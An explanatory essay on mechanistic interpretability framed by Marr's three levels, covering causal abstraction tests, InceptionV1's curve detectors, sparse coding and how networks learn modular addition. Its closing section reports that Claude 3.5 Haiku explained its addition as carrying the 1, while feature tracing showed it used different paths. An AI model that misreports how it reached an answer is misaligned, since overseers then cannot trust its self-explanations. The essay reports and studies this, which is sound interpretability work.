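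He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) sort statements about grammar in a similar way. Their algorithmic statement is that a model finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and chooses the matching verb form. Their implementational statement is that a certain set of neurons encodes the subject's number. For the computational level, they suggest that the model can complete sentences grammatically. On Bechtel and Shagrir's reading of Marr, this is only half of a computational claim, because it describes what the model does but not why that is the right thing to do.

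### Testing whether a network runs an algorithm

Two algorithms with the same outputs may differ in their intermediate values. Zednik describes an experiment on networks trained to evaluate expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). One method finishes each bracket before using its result, so after reading the 3, the network should hold 2 − 3 = −1. Another keeps a running total and flips signs where necessary, so at the same point the network should hold 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. The experimenters trained a second network to read such values from the activations, and the results were closer to the running total.

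This is good evidence about what information the activations contain, but it doesn't show that the network uses that information to get its answer. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a stricter test. It places mechanistic interpretability at the algorithmic level and warns that, without such a test, the field's explanations could be "just-so" stories with no connection to the network's workings.

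The test needs an algorithm written out as a set of variables, with a rule for calculating each variable from the others. Researchers assign to each variable its own group of units and a rule for translating the activations of those units into a value of the variable. They may leave some units out. They then make a change inside the network, make the corresponding change in the algorithm, and compare the results. Let τ translate a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and let ω translate a change i to the network into a change to the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every change that has a translation,

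τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

Researchers make most of the changes by patching. They copy the activations for one variable from a run on another input, and do the same with that variable's value in the algorithm. Since few algorithms match a large network exactly, researchers usually report how often the network and the algorithm agree.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate abstraction with a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x and y. It has three units between its input and output:

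- A = x − y, or zero if this is negative
- B = y − x, or zero if this is negative
- C = x + y

The output is half of A + B + C. For the inputs 5 and 3, the units are 2, 0 and 8, so the output is 5.

The network might be running either of two algorithms. The gap algorithm calculates the gap between the two numbers, adds their sum and halves the result. The choice algorithm determines which number is larger and outputs it. Both always give the right answer. To tell them apart, we can run the network on 1 and 9, which gives A = 0 and B = 8, and copy these values into the run on 5 and 3. The units are now 0, 8 and 8, so the output is 8.

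The gap algorithm predicts this. It adds the gap of 8 from the other run to the sum of 5 and 3, which gives 16, and half of 16 is 8. In the choice algorithm, we copy the result that the second number is larger. The algorithm then outputs 3, the second of 5 and 3, so it fails the test.

Geiger and colleagues present the choice algorithm as an abstraction of this network that ignores C and keeps only the information about which of A and B is positive. It agrees with the network on every ordinary run. But the copied values show that the network also uses the size of the gap, so the choice algorithm doesn't meet their definition unless one excludes patches like this one. This mistake shows why the test is useful, since most people would guess the choice algorithm from the network's behaviour.

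The groups of units in this example are easy to find, but features in real networks usually share units. In another of Geiger and colleagues' examples, two units hold two inputs in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees. When the inputs are 1 and 0, the units hold about 0.94 and −0.34, so neither unit stores one input by itself. To deal with this, researchers can rotate the activations back, copy one coordinate, and rotate them again before the network continues.

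### When several algorithms pass

The gap algorithm isn't the only one that passes. We could also assign A to one variable and B and C together to another. Half of B + C is the larger of y and the average of x and y. This odd but correct procedure takes that value and adds half of any amount by which x exceeds y. For 5 and 3, it takes the average, 4, and adds 1. If we copy A = 0 into this run from the run on 1 and 9, the network outputs half of 0 + 0 + 8, or 4, and the algorithm gives 4 + 0, which is also 4.

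Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same problem by listing every candidate explanation for small networks that compute logical functions. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the network under patching.

One can defend the idea of a single algorithm against examples like this one, which group the same network's units in different ways, because both procedures summarize the same three-unit calculation and don't conflict. A more serious problem arises if researchers may translate the activations in any way they like, because then even the choice algorithm can pass. One such translation reads "x is larger" when A is positive or B is negative, and "y is larger" when B is positive or A is negative. Reversing the signs of A and B then changes this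 variable without changing the two numbers. In the run on 5 and 3, the units become −2, 0 and 8, and the output is 3, as the choice algorithm predicts. Apart from ties, which don't affect the answer, this works for every pair of inputs.

Something has clearly gone wrong, since the network never gives A or B a negative value by itself. The translation now largely determines the number. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved more generally, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, that under fairly mild assumptions a sufficiently flexible translation can match any network to any algorithm. They also obtained perfect scores with language models whose weights were still random and which couldn't do the task.

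The natural reply is to allow only simple translations, such as rotating the activations and then dividing them into groups. This rules out the sign-reversing trick, but it also brings back the assumption behind sparse autoencoders that networks store features as directions. If a network stores some variable in a more complicated way, the restricted test will miss it. Davies and Khakzar describe the same dilemma for probes, small networks trained to read a property from another network's activations. A simple probe may miss information that the activations contain, while a complex one may learn to solve the task on its own.

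Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the idea that each network has a unique explanation. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science, that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. Likewise, they argue, a network that predicts new cases well must have captured some structure in the world, and an explanation that correctly predicts the network's activations at every layer has probably captured the network's structure. This is a good reason to think that there is something to find, and matching the activations at every layer is a stricter test than matching the outputs. But the argument doesn't establish that the explanation is unique, since the gap algorithm and the odd procedure both predict the effects of patching perfectly. The most detailed description would be unique, but it is the complete record of the calculation, which Ayonrinde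 and Jaburi themselves regard as trivial.

Méloux and colleagues also suggest that researchers may not need a unique explanation if the one they have lets them predict and control the network. That seems sufficient for many engineering purposes. It is a less satisfying answer to Marr's question of which algorithm a system uses, because two explanations could work equally well but describe different procedures. The function itself is not in doubt, since every algorithm considered here returns the larger of two numbers.

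### A two-step circuit in a large model

Keller and Eisenmann's main example of a circuit in a large model is Claude 3.5 Haiku naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers at Anthropic, which built the model, drew a graph of the features that contributed to its answer. In the graph, activity for Dallas leads to activity for Texas, which leads to the answer, Austin. Keller and Eisenmann describe this as two-step symbolic reasoning and put it at the algorithmic level.

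The claim that the model finds the state before the capital is certainly at the algorithmic level. A model that had simply memorised that Dallas goes with Austin would give the same answer. Patching can test the claim, because replacing the activity for Texas with the activity for California should change the answer to Sacramento. A model could also use both routes at once, and then the patch might have only a partial effect.

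Facts about which features take part in a circuit, and in which layers, belong to the implementational level. They are less clear-cut than they appear in the finished graph, because people have to label the features by hand and group similar ones. Keller and Eisenmann add that some features are hard to interpret, so the method works only for some prompts.

The graph doesn't show why the two-step method suits the task, but in this case the reasons are easy to work out. A city normally lies in one state and a state has one capital, so looking up one fact and then the other gives a definite answer. The method also saves memory. Suppose that, for each of 1,000 American cities, a model has to give ten facts about the city's state, such as its capital or largest city. Memorising every answer separately takes 10,000 entries. Storing each city's state and ten facts about each of the 50 states takes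 1,000 + 500, or 1,500. Anyone could work out these reasons from facts about geography and storage without opening the model, much as Marr worked out the rules for stereo vision from facts about surfaces. The graph also doesn't show whether the saving led training to produce the circuit.

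## A curve-detecting circuit compared with Marr's account of edges

The closest counterpart to Marr's edge filter in a trained network is probably a group of ten curve-detecting units in InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014 that learned to name the objects in photographs. Researchers at OpenAI expected to study these units for about a week but spent months on them. Even so, their account may not explain why detecting curves suits the network's task.

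### Identifying the units

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses the curve detectors as a test case for the broader claim that the features inside networks are understandable and the weights between them form readable algorithms. Many researchers doubted this. Some thought image classifiers recognised little more than texture, and that a unit that seemed to detect ears might really detect something that often appears with them. Almost everyone accepted that networks contain edge detectors, so curves were a modest next step. Each of the ten curve detectors responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels and prefers a different orientation.

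The obvious way to find out what a unit detects is to look at the photographs that excite it most. For one of the ten, known as 3b:379, many of these photographs show clocks. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, needed tests that could tell a curve detector from a clock detector, so they did the following:

- They adjusted the pixels of an image to make the unit as active as possible. This always produced curves, even when they rewarded variety. Everything in such an image is there because it excites the unit, so the curve can't just be a companion of the real cause.
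- They multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight, to find which parts of a photograph had excited the unit. The curves in the photographs were responsible.
- They drew artificial curves. Some of these simple drawings raised the unit's activation 24 standard deviations above its average, and changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.
- They drew angles and gradually rounded them off. The rounder the angle, the stronger the response.
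- They rotated photographs that excited one unit. As its activation fell, that of the unit with the next orientation rose.

Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing how active the unit was for each. His labels matched the activations well. Patches that strongly excited the unit contained curves, and those that most strongly inhibited it contained curves more than 45 degrees away from its preferred orientation.

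Weak responses are harder to interpret. The unit is active for only 11% of patches, and usually weakly, so strong responses are a tiny fraction of the total. Cammarata and colleagues therefore multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurs, so that an activation of 1,000 that occurs once counts as much as an activation of 10 that occurs 100 times. On this measure, clear and imperfect curves make up 55% of the unit's output. They consider this figure conservative, because many of the remaining patches contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed. They may be right, but they found those curves by looking at what had activated the unit, so this evidence is weaker than the blind labels.

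The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or radius could change the activation by several standard deviations. The evidence that the units detect curves is strong, but the units don't measure curves precisely.

### How the weights detect a curve

The first layer of InceptionV1 contains many Gabor filters, small striped patterns of positive and negative weights that each respond to edges in one orientation. Later layers combine these into detectors for lines and small curves, and then into the ten curve detectors.

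Olah and colleagues examined the last step most closely. A 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position, connects each earlier curve detector to each later one. If the two detectors prefer the same orientation, the positive weights lie along an arc shaped like the curve itself. At each point on the arc, the later unit in effect detects a smaller curve tangent to the arc. If they prefer opposite orientations, so that one curve bends the other way, the weights along the arc are negative.

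In a simplified version of this circuit, the later unit takes input from three points on an arc. At each point, it adds the activation of a detector for curves that bend the right way and subtracts that of a detector for curves that bend the wrong way. A matching curve gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and an opposing curve gives −3, which the network replaces with zero. A straight line is tangent to both kinds of curve, so it might activate both detectors at half strength. The two activations then cancel at every point, giving zero. The real units respond slightly to straight edges, so their weights don't balance exactly.

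The weights for the other orientations are nearly the same pattern, rotated. In a follow-up article, *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a network in which half the units had to come in 16 rotated copies. The network was very inaccurate because they made no effort to tune it, but it also learned curve detectors. Curve detectors also appear in AlexNet and several other networks, though Olah and colleagues called their evidence for such similarities between networks anecdotal.

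Tolerance for size seems to work differently from tolerance for rotation. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) describes an experiment that isolated the weights behind a circle detector's response to particular arcs. The detector used separate sets of weights for arcs in different orientations, but the same set for arcs of different sizes in the same orientation.

### Writing the weights by hand

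The most demanding test was to build the curve detectors from scratch. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of artificial curve detectors themselves and compared them with the learned ones in InceptionV1. A small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers (Olah 2020, slides for *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*). The artificial detectors responded to drawn curves in approximately the same way as the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

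Rohin Shah, who summarised the work in his *Alignment Newsletter*, was impressed that one of the researchers had set roughly 50,000 parameters without looking at the original network. Symmetry made this much easier. Shah estimated that symmetry reduces how much there is to understand by a factor of about 50, since someone who understands one rotated copy largely understands the rest.

The researchers knew enough to program a curve detector, so their work passes the test that Marr said the discovery of hand cells had failed. However, Shah noted that the handwritten version does not handle colours and textures as the learned one does. This is a serious omission, because much of the difficulty of finding curves in photographs comes from the colours and textures around them. The experiment therefore confirms the researchers' account of how the network assembles a curve, but does not fully explain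 how it recognises one in a photograph.

### What sparse autoencoders added

The ten units cover orientations unevenly, leaving two large gaps. Cammarata and colleagues thought "double curve" detectors, which respond to curves in two very different orientations, might help fill them.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers. Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves that the known detectors did not cover. No single unit corresponded to these new features, so anyone examining units one at a time would have missed them.

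The autoencoder decomposed one double curve unit mainly into three features: two ordinary curve detectors and another double one. To test whether this double feature was an artifact of the method, Gorton trained two more autoencoders with higher penalties for using features. As the penalty rose, the double feature weakened and the two ordinary ones strengthened. This suggests that the double feature was an artifact, but it also shows that the list of features depends partly on the penalty the researcher chooses.

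Gorton first looked for the new curve detectors in one branch of the layer, a group of units that process the image separately from the rest. Gorton then trained an autoencoder on the whole layer and found that many features were spread over several branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weights in the original branch. The ten units thus approximate a larger family of directions. Gorton presented these results as early examples rather than a systematic survey. They give a better list of what the network represents, but they don't explain why it represents those things.

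### What Marr's edge theory has that this account lacks

Marr and Hildreth's theory and the work on InceptionV1 answer different questions well.

| Question | Marr and Hildreth's edge filter | Curve detectors in InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| What does it respond to? | Changes in brightness at one scale | Curves near one orientation, over a wide range of radii |
| How does it work? | It blurs the image, takes the second derivative and marks sign changes | It adds evidence for smaller curves along an arc and subtracts evidence for opposing ones |
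| What carries it out? | Possibly cells in the retina and visual cortex | Known units and weights |
| Why is the result informative? | Brightness changes have local causes, so changes that coincide across scales usually share one | Later units use it to detect circles, spirals and solid shapes |
| Why this filter and not another? | A Gaussian gives the best compromise between being narrow in space and narrow in frequency | No comparable argument |

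The account of InceptionV1 is much stronger on the second and third questions. Marr could only guess whether the brain looked for zero-crossings, whereas Olah and colleagues could read the network's weights. They had also set out to answer these questions. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), an article in the same series, compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program and describes the problem as understanding how the weights produce the model's behaviour.

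Knowing which later units use the curve detectors helps with the fourth question, but it mostly raises the same question about those units. If curves are useful for detecting circles, one can ask why circles are useful for naming objects. The best answers eventually refer to something outside the network. For example, a unit in the next layer at first seemed to be another curve detector with some confusing secondary responses. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. A round rim seen this way looks like an ellipse, which explains why the unit responds to several differently oriented curves.

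One property of the curve detectors shows how difficult the "why" can be, even for someone who has all the weights. The units respond more strongly when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues considered several explanations:

- Many important curves have such lines, as on the spokes of a wheel or the markings around a clock face.
- The lines help the network detect fur.
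- The lines provide a stronger contrast with the curve than a plain background does.
- The lines have no use, and the preference is a side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector.

They did not clearly favour any of the explanations. The first two are about the environment, and the last is about how the circuit is built. The weights show that the preference exists, but not which explanation is right. If a network trained on photographs without wheels, clocks or fur still had the preference, that would favour the last two explanations. Cammarata and colleagues did find it in networks trained on photographs of places, but those photographs may also contain plenty of wheels and clocks.

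### Edge filters from the statistics of photographs

It is possible to explain a filter without looking inside the system that uses it. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges. They derived edge-like filters from photographs of natural scenes and a preference for describing each one with few active elements. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, treated each small patch of an image as a sum of patterns and looked for the set of patterns that minimised

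E = Σₓ [I(x) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

Here I(x) is the brightness at pixel x, φᵢ is the i-th pattern, and aᵢ is the amount of that pattern in the patch. As in a sparse autoencoder's objective, the first term is the reconstruction error, and the second, weighted by λ, penalizes using many patterns at once. S can be the absolute value, for example, and σ is a scaling constant. For each patch, the algorithm finds the amounts aᵢ that make E small, then adjusts the patterns φᵢ slightly to reduce E further. It repeats both steps over many patches.

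Nothing in the formula mentions edges. The best patterns depend on the images, as a row of four pixels can show. Suppose each image contains one bright spot, as in (1, 0, 0, 0). If each pattern is a spot at one position, one pattern in the amount of 1 reconstructs the image. Now suppose the patterns are waves that cover the whole row:

½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, −1, 1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1)

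Adding half of each wave also gives (1, 0, 0, 0) exactly, but this uses all four patterns, and the amounts add up to 2 instead of 1. The penalty therefore favours spots here, though it would favour waves if the images were waves like these.

For natural scenes, the algorithm learned patterns that were confined to a small area, had a definite orientation, and responded to a limited range of spatial frequencies. Simple cells in the visual cortex have all three properties. The sparseness requirement is important. In a companion paper, Olshausen and Field (1996) showed that principal components analysis, which has no such requirement and finds patterns from the correlations between pairs of pixels, does not produce a full set of filters like those of simple cells. Because the correlations in natural images are much the same everywhere, its patterns tend to spread across the whole patch.

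This comes close to a computational theory in Marr's sense, because it states a goal and shows that edge-like filters achieve it for the kind of images we see. Braun (2021), in *Lecture 15 Sparse coding*, calls it a computational hypothesis about sensory cortex. It doesn't depend on one particular algorithm. A tutorial by Olshausen includes a circuit that finds the amounts by having units inhibit one another.

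However, Olshausen and Field's theory takes the statistics of photographs as given. Explaining why a few local patterns are enough to describe a photograph requires something like Marr's point that brightness changes have local causes. The theories also lead to different filters. Marr and Hildreth chose a single circular filter to reduce computation, whereas Olshausen and Field's filters are oriented because describing a long edge takes fewer elongated patterns than circular ones. The best filter therefore depends on its purpose as well as on the environment.

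InceptionV1 learned to name objects, not to describe images sparsely. Its edge filters probably arise for reasons related to those in sparse coding, since the two goals lead to similar filters when the images are similar. But sparse coding shows only that edge filters suit natural images. Showing that they help with naming objects for the same reason would take further evidence.

### Could there be a similar theory of curves?

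*Zoom In* and *Curve Detectors* don't derive curve detectors from the statistics of images, but research on human and machine vision suggests how such a derivation might begin.

Many of the curves in a photograph are the outlines of solid objects. Månsson explains that the outline of a smooth surface is formed by the points where the line of sight just grazes it. Outlines therefore carry information about where objects end and what shape they have. If matter forms smooth, cohesive objects, as Marr assumed for stereo vision, a short piece of outline will usually be nearly straight. Over longer distances, a straight line is a poor approximation. On a circle with a radius of 60 pixels, the tangent is less than one pixel from the circle after 10 pixels, but more than three pixels away after 20. A detector that covers a larger patch therefore has to allow for bending, most simply by matching an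 arc.

Orabona, Metta and Sandini describe a related rule from models of how people join pieces of a contour. Under this rule, two short edges belong to the same curve if both are tangent to one circle. The weights in InceptionV1 implement something similar by detecting small curves tangent to a single arc. Baker and Kellman (2021), in *Constant curvature modeling of abstract shape representation*, propose that human vision stores an outline as a chain of arcs, each with constant curvature. Their model balances accuracy against simplicity, much as Olshausen and Field's objective does.

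These ideas make it plausible that curve detectors suit photographs of solid objects. To turn them into a theory comparable to sparse coding, someone would have to state an objective, measure how edges are arranged in photographs, and show that units like those in InceptionV1 are a good solution. The theory should also predict some of the units' peculiarities, such as their tolerance for a wide range of radii and their preference for different colours on either side of the curve. The colour preference may be easier to explain, since an outline usually separates two different surfaces.

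For some other features, Olah and colleagues offer part of a "why". InceptionV1 has units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth variation on the other. The researchers had not expected to find them, but think they help detect the boundaries of objects, particularly in front of an out-of-focus background. This explanation depends on the fact that a camera lens focuses sharply at only one distance, so a sudden change from sharp to blurred often means a change in depth.

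In the middle layers, rotated copies of features become less common and mirror-image pairs more common. This is probably because edges can run in any direction, whereas dogs in photographs are usually upright and face left or right. Olah and colleagues also found that the network first builds a car detector from wheels below and windows above, then spreads the car feature over units that mainly detect dogs. They suggest that this saves units and causes little confusion as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

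The explanations for later layers depend increasingly on the task that people set. InceptionV1 has many units for dogs' heads, snouts and fur because it was trained to distinguish more than a hundred breeds. This explanation is as good as the ones Marr gave for edge filters, but it depends on one set of labeled photographs. Those units would be of little use in a network trained to name furniture.

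## Addition in trained networks, described at all three levels

Marr explained his levels with a cash register that adds, and addition is now among the computations researchers understand best in trained networks. For one kind of small network, they can say what it computes, by what procedure and with which units. They also have a mathematical argument for why training favours such units, which the account of the curve detectors lacked. Language models can add too, but accounts of how they do it conflict.

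### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 113. Each network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For 60 and 70, the sum is 130, so the answer is 17. A cash register that started again from zero at 113 would compute the same function. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 61 comes after 60.

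There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. Memorising the training pairs could not produce correct answers on unseen ones, so the network must have found a general method.

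Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights that the network arranges the numbers around a circle and adds by turning. A clock face does the same modulo 12. Three hours after ten o'clock it is one o'clock, and the network's procedure would reach that answer as follows:

1. Represent each number by the cosine and sine of its angle on the clock face, at 30 degrees per hour. Ten is at 300 degrees, which gives 0.5 and −0.87. Three is at 90 degrees, which gives 0 and 1.
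2. Combine them with the trigonometric identities for the sum of two angles. The new cosine is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the new sine is −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These belong to an angle of 30 degrees.
3. Give each possible answer a score, the cosine of the difference between its angle and 30 degrees. One o'clock gets the highest possible score, 1.

The numbers on either side of the right answer, 0 and 2, score 0.87, which isn't much lower. With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours would score 0.998. The network solves this problem by using several circles at once and adding the scores. A circle with frequency 5, for example, multiplies every angle by 5, so that consecutive numbers are 150 degrees apart. For 10 + 3 modulo 12, two circles give these scores:

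| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 11 or 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 or 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 or 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 6 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its score for the answer c is approximately

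Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k runs over the five frequencies and αₖ sets how much each one counts. If they all counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2. The best wrong answers, which are 16 away from the right one, would score about 2.6.

To test whether the network relies on these waves, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the calculation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces). Keeping only the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. The last layer of units affects the scores mainly along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, and deleting them made the network worse than random guessing.

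This is an unusually complete account in Marr's terms. At the implementational level, 433 of the 512 units in that layer closely follow a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The circles and the trigonometric identities belong to the algorithmic level. At the computational level, the function is addition modulo 113, and the method works because adding 3, for instance, moves every number the same distance around the circle. The network computes this function simply because the researchers chose it.

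### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can compute the same function with different algorithms, though. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar networks to add modulo 59. One, an ordinary transformer, used the procedure above, which they call the clock. In the other, they fixed the attention so that it always weighted the inputs equally. That network also placed the numbers on circles but used a different procedure, which they call the pizza.

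The pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On a clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 3 is at (0.25, 0.07), in the direction of 15 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 30 degrees, or one o'clock. Other pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, though some, such as the one for 5 and 8, are on the opposite side. Each possible answer has its own line, and the regions closest to each line look like slices of a pizza.

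The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint between 10 and 4 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 11 and 5, although the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 4. No two of 59 evenly spaced numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are, and the network is less reliable on those. Several circles can compensate, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

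This weakness also helps to identify the algorithm. With w for the angle between consecutive numbers, the two algorithms score an answer c as follows:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

On the clock face, the pizza algorithm gives the right answer a score of 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. The clock algorithm gives both right answers a score of 1. In the network with fixed attention, the scores depended strongly on the difference between the inputs. For single circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

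Marr said that an algorithm can suit one kind of hardware better than another, and these networks are a clear example. The clock algorithm has to multiply values from its two inputs, which attention makes possible. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which two ordinary units can compute together, because one outputs x when x is positive and the other outputs −x when x is negative. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, the algorithm that networks tended to learn changed abruptly. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used procedures without any circles.

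### One algorithm or several?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that a common method underlies these differences. The paper compares this method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose we know only that the answer to 10 + 3 modulo 12 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and by 4. The first remainder narrows the answer to 1, 4, 7 or 10, and the second narrows it to 1, 5 or 9, so the answer must be 1.

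Since 113 is prime, it can't be split into smaller factors like this, but a wave of frequency 14 still gives partial information about the answer. Its crests are about 8 apart, so a unit that follows the wave can indicate that the answer is near 0, 8, 16, 24 and so on. Waves of other frequencies give different information, and only the right answer fits all of them well. The best wrong answers in the earlier calculation were 16 away from the right one because numbers at that distance are close to a crest on three of the five waves.

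McCracken and colleagues also estimate how many frequencies a network needs. For randomly chosen frequencies, they prove a bound that grows with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, four frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the right answer outscores every wrong one by more than 10% of its own score. For a modulus ten times as large, six are enough. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically.

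They trained both kinds of transformer, as well as networks without attention, with up to four layers. In the first layer, nearly every unit followed a single wave, in both clock and pizza networks. Replacing the units' activity with fitted waves usually left the accuracy unchanged, although the formulas for later transformer layers also needed products of waves. With a modulus of 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact remainders, as expected if they were using something like the Chinese remainder theorem.

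This is good evidence that the networks have something important in common, but it doesn't refute Zhong and colleagues. The clock and pizza algorithms still lead to different predictions about which sums a network will do worse on. McCracken and colleagues' description leaves out this difference, as a general description of long division leaves out how someone remembers the digits. Whether the networks run one algorithm or two depends on how much detail we count as part of an algorithm.

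In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues place their abstract algorithm at Marr's computational level. This is partly right, because Marr included the logic of the strategy at that level, and combining several vague clues is a strategy one can state without mentioning units or weights. However, choosing frequencies and giving each unit a wave is a procedure for computing the function, and others would also work. It seems better to call all of it an algorithm described in less detail.

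### Why training favours waves

A network can add modulo a prime without using waves, so why training keeps producing them needs an explanation. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derives them from a general principle. A network's margin is the smallest gap, across all examples, between the score of the right answer and the score of the best wrong answer. Larger weights make this gap larger, so the paper compares networks whose weights have the same total size and shows which of them have the largest possible margin.

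They consider a network with one layer of units between its input and output. A unit adds a weight u for the first number to a weight v for the second, squares the result, and multiplies it by an output weight w for each possible answer:

(uₐ + v_b)² w_c

The square contains 2uₐv_b, so these units can multiply without attention. Any set of weights is a mixture of waves of different frequencies. Morwani and colleagues show that a unit's average contribution to the gap is proportional to a sum over frequencies, where each term is the product of the amounts of that frequency in u, v and w.

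This sum is largest when the unit uses a single frequency. Suppose u, v and w each have a total squared size of 1. If all three consist of the same wave, the sum is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If each is divided equally between the same two frequencies, each part has size about 0.71, and the sum is 0.71³ + 0.71³, or about 0.71. For a prime modulus p and at least 4(p − 1) units, every network with the largest margin has single-frequency units whose waves are aligned to reinforce the right answer.

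Such a network also uses every frequency, according to the theorem. This helps separate the right answer from the wrong ones. If we add all 56 possible waves for a modulus of 113 with equal weights, the right answer scores 56 and every wrong answer scores exactly −0.5.

Unlike the network in the theorem, the one that Nanda and colleagues studied used only five frequencies. It was also a transformer, it set negative values to zero instead of squaring, and it was trained with a different penalty on large weights. Morwani and colleagues trained a network of the type in their theorem. Its margin approached the predicted value, and each unit used almost exactly one frequency. When they used the more common kind of unit and penalty, each unit still used mainly one frequency, but less exactly. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a second layer, or letting the network learn its own input representation,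 reduces the frequencies from all of them to a few, but they say they don't know why.

The theorem mainly explains the outcome of training. Other solutions also answer every sum correctly, and Morwani and colleagues construct one whose weights aren't simple waves. Correct answers don't require a large margin, but training favours one because it rewards confident answers and penalises large weights. Morwani and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem showing that the best solution approaches the largest margin as the penalty becomes very small. Nanda and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the penalty matters. The wave circuit formed while the total size of the weights was falling, well before the network could answer new sums, and the sudden improvement came as the network lost its memorised answers. Without the penalty or some substitute, the network did not grok.

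But the proof also shows something about addition itself. The formula multiplies the amounts of the same frequency in u, v and w, and never mixes frequencies, because shifting a wave around the circle produces another wave of the same frequency. This fact about the problem would be true even if nobody had ever trained a network. In this respect the proof resembles Marr and Hildreth's argument for the Gaussian filter. Both also depend on a choice of measure, which in the proof is how to measure the size of the weights. But Marr and Hildreth's requirements came from the needs of a viewer, while the margin matters because of how people train networks.

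### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Language models learn arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict text, and no comparable theorem explains how they add. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) notes that even modular addition in language models is still hard to explain theoretically. Researchers have instead tried to identify the procedure the models follow.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. The features form two parallel paths. One combines a feature for numbers near 36 with one for numbers near 60 to estimate the sum as near 92. The other finds the last digit. It uses a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which indicates that the sum ends in 5. Together the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is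 closest to 92.

The rough estimate only has to be within 5 of the right answer. Neither path uses the school method of carrying a digit from one column to the next. The estimate already accounts for 6 and 9 adding up to more than 10.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got its answer. The model's explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. This is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but when they traced the features again for the longer prompt, they found the same two paths and no sign that the model had used the method it described. They think the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through weight adjustments that nobody designed. In Marr's terms, the model described a different algorithm for the same function.

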